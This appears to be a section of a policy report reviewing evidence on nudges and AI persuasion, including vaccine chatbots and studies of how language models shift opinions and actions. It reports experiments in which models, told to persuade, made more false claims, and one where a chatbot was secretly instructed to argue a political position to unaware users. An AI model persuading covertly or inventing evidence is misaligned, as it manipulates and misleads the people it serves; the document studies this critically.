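Many of the American nudge units' letters and emails did very little, and more elaborate messages can fail too. Piltch-Loeb, Shen and colleagues ran a university trial, not a government one, in April and May 2024. They showed short videos to 1,403 American adults who had had a COVID-19 vaccine before but no dose since September 2023 (*Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Among Adults*, 2025).

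The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three videos. One rebutted false claims about how well the vaccine works, another drew on cognitive behavioural therapy to address the reasoning that leads people to put off vaccination, and the third was a standard public health announcement. Everyone then got two reminders with a link to find a vaccination site. The videos are closer to persuasion than to nudging, but the reminders are ordinary nudges.

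Before watching, 70% of participants said they were at least somewhat willing to have another dose. Four weeks later, 17 of the 1,403 reported getting one: 1.5% of those who saw the therapy-based video, 0.9% of those who saw the rebuttal and 1.3% of those who saw the standard announcement.

So few people were vaccinated that the trial provides little evidence about which video is best. Compared with the standard video, the therapy-based one could have lowered uptake by as much as 1.3 pp or raised it by as much as 1.8 pp, a range that includes the 1.4 pp average from the nudge units' trials. The reminders might also have helped a little in all three groups, since there was no untreated group for comparison. A month later, the share of people very willing to be vaccinated was 7 pp higher in the rebuttal video group than in the standard group, but it had already been 7.5 pp higher at the start.

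An assistant might help with this kind of failure because it can ask people what is stopping them. The researchers had designed the therapy-based video partly for people who said they had not made time, yet 87% of participants reported no barriers to making an appointment. If a jobseeker is ignoring the care course because she thinks she has to pay for it, the assistant could clear that up with one question. If she just doesn't want to work in care, not enrolling is the right result. A team that sees every refusal as a problem to fix could make the assistant keep asking, which would turn an ineffective but harmless nudge into pestering.

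### Pension savings that leak away

Automatic pension enrolment, the standard example of a nudge that works, gets many more people into pensions. Its effect on how much they save is smaller and shrinks over time.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that changed their retirement plans between 2005 and 2011. The firms began enrolling new staff automatically, raising contributions automatically each year, or both. The changes covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

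Using the methods of early studies, automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases in workplace savings plans appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues followed the money for longer, they found an increase of 0.6%. Workers who had to opt in raised their own contributions over time and partly caught up with those enrolled automatically. Only 40% of workers due for an automatic increase accepted the first one, whereas early research had suggested 85%. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

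Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of automatic increases is higher in some larger data sets. But workers at other firms also withdraw their savings early. In one data set of more than two million savers, 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole balance. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey, and also found large gains at 12 months but only modest ones at 36. Automatic enrolment still made savings significantly more equal, so people who would otherwise have saved very little benefited more than the small average gain suggests.

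Some of the extra pension saving from automatic enrolment is also offset by debt. Britain introduced automatic enrolment gradually, and for firms with 2 to 29 employees the start date depended on the last two digits of a payroll tax number, which are effectively random. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) used this to compare people enrolled earlier and later, across about 160,000 employers. Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average person's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. The debt is about a fifth of the total pension gain, but roughly half of what the employees themselves paid in, because employers and tax relief supplied the rest.

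It is unclear whether this borrowing was harmful. People also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, and after 41 months the share with a recent loan default had fallen by 1.6 percentage points. Borrowing a little to collect an employer's contribution can be sensible, but people may also borrow because they don't notice that their take-home pay has dropped. Beshears and colleagues could not tell which was happening.

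*Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examined civilian staff whom the US Army had enrolled automatically. It found no clear rise in debt, and little evidence of financial distress after four years. But its sample was much smaller than the British study's, and it could not rule out extra debt worth up to 28% of the added contributions, which is more than the British study found.

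Reminders can shift costs in the same way. The British researchers cite Medina (2021), who found that reminders to pay credit card bills reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees. An evaluation that measured only late fees would have missed that increase and judged the reminders a success.

An assistant could ask about these side effects before it suggests anything. It could ask about expensive debts when discussing pensions, and about childcare and the cost of the bus when discussing the care course. This would probably prevent some of the harm, as long as the designers made the assistant raise matters that might lower enrolment. The slower side effects would be no easier to detect than they are now, because they appeared in payroll and credit records three or four years later, and a chat transcript ends when the person closes the app.

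### The cost of being nudged

People who receive a reminder and do nothing still have to read it, and some feel annoyed or guilty. Take-up figures don't measure these burdens.

Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, tested email reminders with a Danish charity. About 17,000 past donors received an email asking them to give within ten days, and a randomly chosen group got a reminder a week later. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, the reminder increased donations by 66% and unsubscribing by 76%. When the researchers counted the future gifts lost from people who unsubscribed, the charity's total gain from the appeal was a third smaller.

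In a second experiment, with 43,000 donors, the charity told one group that it would send only one email in the next three months. Fewer of them unsubscribed, which suggests that people were leaving to avoid future emails. Damgaard and Gravert estimated from these choices that people would pay $2.35 to avoid a reminder. That estimate depends heavily on their model of how donors weigh the annoyance against the pleasure of giving, so it is best read as evidence that the amount is well above zero.

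Even slight annoyance adds up when few people respond. If a reminder raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points, about 71 people must receive it for each extra enrolment. If the annoyance is valued at $2.35 per reminder, that comes to about $168 per extra enrolment. At 0.49 percentage points, the typical effect for work and education, it is about $480. A jobseeker may mind a message about free training less than a donor minds an appeal for money, or she may mind it more because it comes from the department that pays her benefits.

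Allcott and Kessler (2019) found in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* that home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours, did more good than harm overall. However, standard evaluations ignore the reports' downsides for the people who get them, and might overstate the benefits by $620 million.

An assistant that waits for people to start the conversation should annoy them less than a mailing list does, but one that starts conversations itself could be worse. A donor loses nothing by unsubscribing, whereas a jobseeker who mutes a government assistant because it keeps mentioning care work may also miss a message about money she is owed. This is a guess about how people would behave, though it follows the pattern in the Danish data.

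### How a nudge can help the average and move the wrong people

A nudge can also raise take-up but leave people worse off overall. Suppose an employment department messages 1,000 jobseekers about the care course. The course would be worth £1,000 each to 500 of them, but they tend to ignore official messages. The other 500 read everything the department sends and already have better plans, so switching would cost them £500 each. If the message persuades 5 people in the first group and 15 in the second, enrolment rises by 2 percentage points, which is better than the average government nudge. But the first group gains £5,000 while the second loses £7,500, a net loss of £2,500.

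*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general theory. In its model, a person buys something if its value to them, plus any mistake they make about that value, plus the nudge's effect, is greater than its price. A perfect nudge would cancel each person's mistake, but real nudges move some people too much and others too little.

Large mistakes do disproportionate damage. If someone overvalues sugary drinks by 10p, the error changes their decision only when the choice was close, and then they lose at most 10p. Doubling the error roughly doubles both the number of wrong choices and the average loss from each, so the total harm rises about fourfold. Harm therefore grows with the square of the error. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how much the errors differ between people.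 A nudge can reduce the average error but increase the variance.

A nudge can reduce shoppers' average error while increasing their average squared error. For example, if one shopper overvalues a drink by £1 and another values it correctly, their average error is 50p and their average squared error is 0.5. A health label has no effect on the first shopper but worries the second into undervaluing the drink by 60p. The average error falls to 20p, which looks like an improvement, but the average squared error rises to 0.68.

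If the government has already set a tax that offsets people's average error, a nudge no longer needs to correct that average. Whether it helps or does harm then depends only on whether it makes people's errors more or less alike.

Allcott and colleagues tested product labels in two online experiments. In one, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks before and after seeing a health label, and about a fifth of them were sent a drink they had picked. In the other, people made hypothetical choices between leasing a more and a less fuel-efficient car. All the labels reduced demand for the less healthy or less efficient option, but the effects varied widely from person to person, and the drink labels most influenced the people who were least biased to begin with. Without a tax, the drink labels were slightly beneficial overall and the car labels slightly harmful. With the best possible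 tax, both kinds were harmful. Graphic warnings on drinks reduced demand more than plain nutrition facts did, but their overall effect was worse.

The exact figures probably don't apply outside the experiments, because nobody leased a car and the estimates of who was biased about drinks relied on survey questions about nutrition and self-control. Still, the basic problem is probably common. Saccardo and colleagues found that nudges tend to have the most effect on people who are already keen, and a department that records only total take-up can't tell whether the people who responded were the ones who stood to gain.

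Conversation could help most here, because an assistant can ask the jobseeker what she already has in mind and drop the subject if her plan is better. Allcott and Kessler estimated that sending energy reports to the right households would double the benefits, which gives some idea of the value of good targeting. But the ability to target people could make things worse if the department judges the assistant by enrolments. The easiest people to enrol may be those who trust the government most or find it hard to say no, and a system tuned to raise enrolment would increasingly target them whether or not the course suited them. Both outcomes are speculative, and which is likelier depends on how the department measures success.

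### When a nudge takes the place of a policy

A nudge may also do harm by making a stronger policy less likely. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, reported six experiments in which people considered ways to reduce carbon emissions. Support for a carbon tax fell when the options also included a nudge that put households on green electricity by default. One experiment involved people who worked in policymaking. The researchers attribute the drop in support to the false hope that a nudge can solve the problem without much sacrifice.

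Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater went further in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), which criticises a line of research they had both long supported. The "i-frame" is the view that a social problem results from individual weaknesses, while the "s-frame" is a focus on the rules, prices and institutions around people. Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies opposed to regulation promote the i-frame, and that behavioural scientists have unwittingly helped them. They cite the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

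One reply is that few supporters of nudging want it to replace taxes. Allcott and colleagues cite Thaler and Sunstein, and Loewenstein and Chater, for the view that nudges are too weak for that. The labels Allcott's team tested corrected only a small part of the errors the team measured. Another reply is that the displacement is avoidable. In the carbon tax experiments, it disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and people still supported the nudge. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) also found in *Moderating Spillover* that focusing on personal green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it.

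The two frames are also harder to separate than their names suggest. British pension enrolment is a nudge for employees but a legal duty for employers, who must also contribute and can be fined up to £10,000 a day for non-compliance. Chater and Loewenstein make a stronger case that attention and political effort are limited than that there is a direct trade-off between the two frames. The experiments measured only what people said they would support, so they don't show that a government dropped a tax because it had a nudge.

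A state assistant could plausibly make displacement worse, because it is more impressive to announce than a redesigned letter. If local care homes are short of staff because the pay is poor, a minister can point to an assistant that is "guiding" people into care work and put off the argument about wages. But the assistant's conversations could also supply evidence for the stronger policy. Suppose 500 jobseekers tell it that they can't take the care course because no nursery near them opens before the first shift. Adding up those answers would give the department a case for funding childcare. Otherwise, each jobseeker gets a helpful list of childminders and the department misses the wider shortage.

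## How persuasive is conversational AI, and why?

A chat of about ten minutes with an AI model moves people's political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, although most of that shift fades within months. The best evidence comes from three studies by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, and its university partners. The models gave reasons, answered objections and tried again, so they were persuading by argument, not just nudging. The topics were politics and charity, so any conclusion about a jobseeker choosing a training course is an inference.

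### How researchers measure a change of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest of the three studies, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100, once at the start and again at the end. In between, the treatment group chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, while a randomly chosen control group had no persuasive chat. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

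The researchers call these units percentage points, but they are points on an opinion scale, not shares of people. An average shift of 10 could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. This differs from the 1.4 percentage points that the average government nudge adds to take-up, which are a share of people.

Participants who chatted with a model were persuaded more than those who read a 200-word argument written by the same model. The effect of chatting was 41% larger with GPT-4o and 52% larger with GPT-4.5, two models from OpenAI.

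### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much a model's size, special training, instructions, and knowledge about the person each add to its persuasiveness.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
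| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 points |

The training method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier chats, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past chats made no detectable difference.

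Ordinary training by the developer can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A supplier's update could therefore make a department's assistant noticeably more persuasive, even if the department never asked for that.

A model's instructions are the easiest factor to change. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before making any argument.

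Personal information added less than a point in every version of the test. The models had people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in later tests also their age, education, politics and other details. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots could use voters' profiles to persuade them of anything, but it may understate what personalised persuasion could do in a jobs service. A jobseeker's records can point to a practical reason to reconsider, such as a care home with school-hours shifts. Knowing someone's age and party doesn't provide that kind of reason to change their mind about tax.

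### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants typed messages to a partner about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. Telling them might have made little difference, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

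| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching was two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their past chats had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about 1 point, which could be chance. No human persuader, coached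 or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The estimated gap was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A department can choose the length and speed of its assistant's replies. Shorter, slower replies would probably make the assistant less persuasive, but they would also frustrate a jobseeker who wants the full entry rules for three courses.

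The contest suited the AI in some ways. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies, which also stopped people from pasting in prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A work coach who has met the same jobseeker every fortnight for six months might be more persuasive.

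### Why piling up facts seems to work

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because of claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The count would include "the course takes six weeks" but not "care work is rewarding."

The 2025 experiments provided the first evidence for this idea. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. In the contest with humans, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers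 found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

It isn't clear why more claims should persuade people. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one fact that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The jobseeker has learned something useful if she changes her mind because the ninth fact is about school-hours shifts, but not if she changes it because nine facts sound like a lot.

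Slowing the AI down made its messages shorter and less frequent as well as reducing the claims in them, so the test of this account does not isolate the effect of the claims. The account also doesn't easily explain why the slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they ended up making only four or five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12, so the debaters must have been doing something else well.

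Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), a separate group at Yale University, found stronger evidence against a simple version of the theory. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. It confirmed that AI is persuasive, as a chat raised support for cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the same instruction to argue with facts gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude models slightly, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The older GPT-4.1 also did worse with it.

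The Yale researchers then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten techniques. Heavy use of sources and numbers had no detectable link with how much people were persuaded. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a politician, had the strongest link. These ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model may use different techniques on people who are already changing their minds. The rating for sources and numbers also doesn't measure how many claims the model made. Claim density still seems to explain much of the persuasiveness of many models. However, a department can't assume that an assistant that uses few facts will be unpersuasive, or that the same instructions will have the same effect on its next model.

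### More persuasive and less accurate

Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, the share for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56%. Training with the judge model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

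The researchers also picked out the 500 chats they predicted would be most persuasive, based on their model, training and instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average chat.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". His explanation for the false claims, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, is that a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts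 inventing it.

If he is right, an assistant could be both persuasive and accurate as long as it stopped when it ran out of facts. GOV.UK Chat is closer to this than a general chatbot is, because it writes its answers from official pages. The accuracy figures also come from models released by May 2025. In the later contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the experts, while others were far less accurate.

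Participants in that contest were very bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

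A government therefore could not rely on complaints or satisfaction scores to detect that an assistant was misleading people. Suppose the assistant tells a jobseeker that nine in ten people who finish a care course find work within a month, when the real figure is six in ten. She would probably feel well informed, and she might trust the number more because it came from the government, so someone else would have to check it.

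### From opinions to actions

A department may not get people to enrol just by improving their opinion of care work. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign but was instructed not to reveal this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a petition page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

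In the first experiment, the chat raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points, and people also gave 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation. In the second, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. These effects on signing are at least nine times the average gain from a government nudge, but the comparison favours the chat. The researchers showed the petition to paid participants as soon as the chat ended, whereas many people who get a government letter never open it.

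The versions of the chat that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. With only 15 combinations, a true correlation of about 0.5 could easily go undetected, so these figures alone don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated.

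Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. A model that could mix all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points. These gaps are fairly small, and having the conversation seems to matter more than the choice of technique.

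Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Nudges also tend to work best on people who are already fairly keen. If a jobseeker is interested in care work but has not applied for a course, an assistant could ask her which evening she will fill in the form, much as nudge units have done in letters. If she dislikes the idea, ten facts about care homes might improve her opinion of the work without getting her onto the course.

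The study that compared AI with human experts also measured donations. The researchers worked with a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity after chatting with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI got more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

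The model in this experiment had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which is also information. So facts can move people to act when they are about the action itself. For the jobseeker, the equivalent might be how many local care homes hire people straight from the course, rather than how badly the country needs carers.

All of these actions took little effort or money. A signature takes a minute, and the researchers had only just given participants the £1. None of the three studies tested anything as demanding as starting a six-week course, which means arranging childcare, travelling and perhaps turning down other work.

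### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion disappears. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to an AI or a human expert five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

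The researchers gave the people in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser did not donate detectably more than the control group.

How much this fading matters depends on the decision. A petition signature still counts if the signer has lost her enthusiasm by the summer, but someone on a training course has to keep turning up. If the assistant talks her into care work and the effect wears off in the third week, she may drop out, having lost the time and perhaps passed up the bookkeeping course. The assistant could talk to her again, but these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations keep the effect alive or just become annoying.

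### Persuasion outside a paid survey

The people in all three studies had agreed to take part and were paid. They gave the models their attention for seven to fourteen minutes, longer than most people would choose to spend on a stranger's views on voting reform.

The British studies also covered issues on which many people have no firm opinion. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested a harder case, voters' choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Scientific American reported that a chat with the AI moved support by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale among more than 2,000 Americans. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed legalising psychedelic drugs. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different (Nature Asia, 2025). The study is not entirely independent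 of the British ones, because Rand was a senior author of both this paper and the 2025 study of 707 issues.

The most serious challenge came in November 2026 from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue with some users about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat about the policy.

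The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open chat moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open chat would have changed it by 21 points.

One reason is that 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Even those who heard the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The chatbot mentioned the policy in passing, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open chat straight after it ended. Among people who had talked about a related subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden persuasion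 had an effect of 0.099, still less than a third of the open chat's.

Some users seem to have noticed the persuasion. Those in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A jobs assistant falls somewhere between the two conditions. A jobseeker who asks about training has raised the subject herself, so the assistant has a reason to discuss care work at length, as in the open chat. But nobody is paying her to listen, and she can close the app after the first reply. If officials only added a quiet instruction to favour care work when it came up, the results with basic income suggest it would change few minds and might make some people trust the service less. Having the assistant argue openly for the course would have a larger effect, and the jobseeker could more easily recognise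 the attempt to persuade her and refuse.

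## Does a chatbot beat a letter or a leaflet at changing what people do?

A chatbot can beat a one-way message at getting people to act, but in the largest government trial it did so by only one percentage point. When researchers compared a short AI chat with official health leaflets, the chat did no better. Some studies report much bigger gains, but they compared the chatbot with no extra help, and one counted bookings as successes. None of these studies involved a jobs service.

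### A chatbot against a single message in Argentina

The trial closest to what a public agency would run began in September 2022 in Chaco, a disadvantaged province in north-east Argentina. The Behavioural Insights Team worked with the provincial and national governments to get more people to have their next COVID-19 vaccine dose. In *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 249,705 adults to three equal groups. One group got a WhatsApp chatbot, another a single WhatsApp message encouraging them to have the dose, and the third nothing.

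People picked their replies to the chatbot from a menu, and it did not use a language model. The software showed them whether they were due a dose, found their nearest vaccination centre, prompted them to choose a day, reminded them the evening before and sent directions. Nudge units commonly use these techniques, and the chatbot format let people reply.

Over the next four weeks, 0.70% of the people who got no message had a dose, according to health ministry records. The single message raised that rate by 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot raised it by 1.56, a difference of 0.99 points. Brown and colleagues accurately say the chatbot more than tripled vaccination compared with no message, but about 98 in every 100 people in the chatbot group still did not have a dose. They put the cost at $46 per extra vaccination, which could be good value.

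We can't tell from the trial whether people responded to the two-way exchange or to the practical help, which the single message lacked. A longer message with the nearest clinic's address and opening hours might have closed part of the gap. The researchers wanted to make vaccination easier for people who were already fairly willing, not to win over objectors, so they left out anyone who had never had a first dose.

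### Two vaccine chatbots with different results

Language models have had their best-known success at changing what people do in Chinese schools. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot for parents of girls aged 12 to 15. HPV causes almost all cervical cancers. Parents in the trial areas had to pay for the vaccine themselves. Like GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot searched official text and used a language model to write the answer.

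The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes, half to the chatbot and half to the usual local promotion of the vaccine. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. The difference, 5.3 percentage points, is nearly four times the average effect of government nudges.

However, 75 of the 92 successes in the chatbot group were bookings that parents reported in a survey. Official records confirmed only 17 vaccinations out of 1,294 parents, against 1 out of 1,377 in the comparison group, which reduces the gain to 1.2 points. Counting only vaccinations understates the effect, because the trial lasted two weeks and the most popular version of the vaccine often had a waiting list of six months or more. But some people who book will not turn up, so the eventual gain in vaccinations is probably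 somewhere between 1.2 points and the gain with bookings included.

Dropouts also add some doubt. The trial lost 309 parents from the chatbot group and 324 from the comparison group, about 19% of each, mostly because parents did not answer the second survey or the researchers could not match it to the first. The final analysis covered the remaining 2,671. If none of the missing parents booked, the booking rates would be 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the comparison group, and the gain would shrink to 4.3 percentage points.

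The share of parents who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Hou and colleagues had originally listed willingness as a main outcome alongside vaccination, but made it secondary before formal enrolment began. The chatbot seems to have helped parents who already liked the idea to act on it. About 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine during the trial, compared with 18% in the other group.

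Some of the effect may have come from reminders rather than the chat itself. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, which also reminded them about the vaccine. The comparison group got no such reminders, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) used a tougher comparison. The trial recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether their children had. Some parents read their own country's official leaflet and others chatted with GPT-4o, in both cases for at least three minutes. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. One version wrote in its normal style and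 another kept its replies to three sentences. A fourth group had neither leaflet nor chatbot.

On a scale from 0 to 100, parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate within a year. Compared with getting nothing, the leaflet raised the rating by 13.5 points straight away, the normal chatbot by 12.1 and the brief one by 8.4. After 45 days, the effect had fallen to 5.9 points for the leaflet and to 3.7 and 3.0 for the chatbots, and neither chatbot's effect was clearly different from zero. The leaflet's lead at that stage could also be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the leaflet worked at least as well as the chatbots than that its effect lasted longer.

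No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who got nothing. But only 82 children in the whole trial had been vaccinated by day 45, and little more than 200 parents in each group were still answering. A trial of that size could easily miss a gain of 1.4 percentage points, and might well miss a gain of 5 points.

Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to drop out. About 19% of them did not give a final rating, compared with 13% of those assigned the leaflet and 10% of those who got nothing. Many of the parents who dropped out of the chatbot groups opened the survey but left before finishing the conversation, even though Sehgal and colleagues were paying them.

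The Chinese chatbot probably did better largely because the parents in its trial were more open to vaccinating. Nearly three-quarters of them were willing at the start, whereas parents in the other trial rated their likelihood of vaccinating at only 27 out of 100. In the petition experiments, too, AI chats won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. The Chinese parents could also return to the chatbot whenever they had a question, and it could tell them where to go and how to book. The length of the conversations does not explain the difference, since a typical parent in the Chinese trial logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes.

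### Flu jabs and electricity meters

Smaller studies report larger effects, but their results are less certain. *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)* (Wang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) tested a flu-vaccine chatbot with 45 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. Three months later, 15 of them had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate survey. Everyone who reported being vaccinated produced a receipt.

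The checking was good, but the comparison was not randomised. Fourteen other eligible people had refused to join the chatbot group, so those who agreed may have been keener on vaccination from the start. The margin of error only just excludes no effect, and a different outcome for one or two people could have changed that. Eight of the 45 never used the chatbot, and none of the eight had the jab. Some of them could not log in, including a man who needed help from his children, who were away.

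Results from chatbots vary widely, even within one city. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* describes a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong in which about 68% of the chatbot group had a flu jab within three months, compared with 2% of the control group. A trial of nearly 250,000 people found a gap of less than 2 percentage points, so a public agency should not base its plans on a gap of 66.

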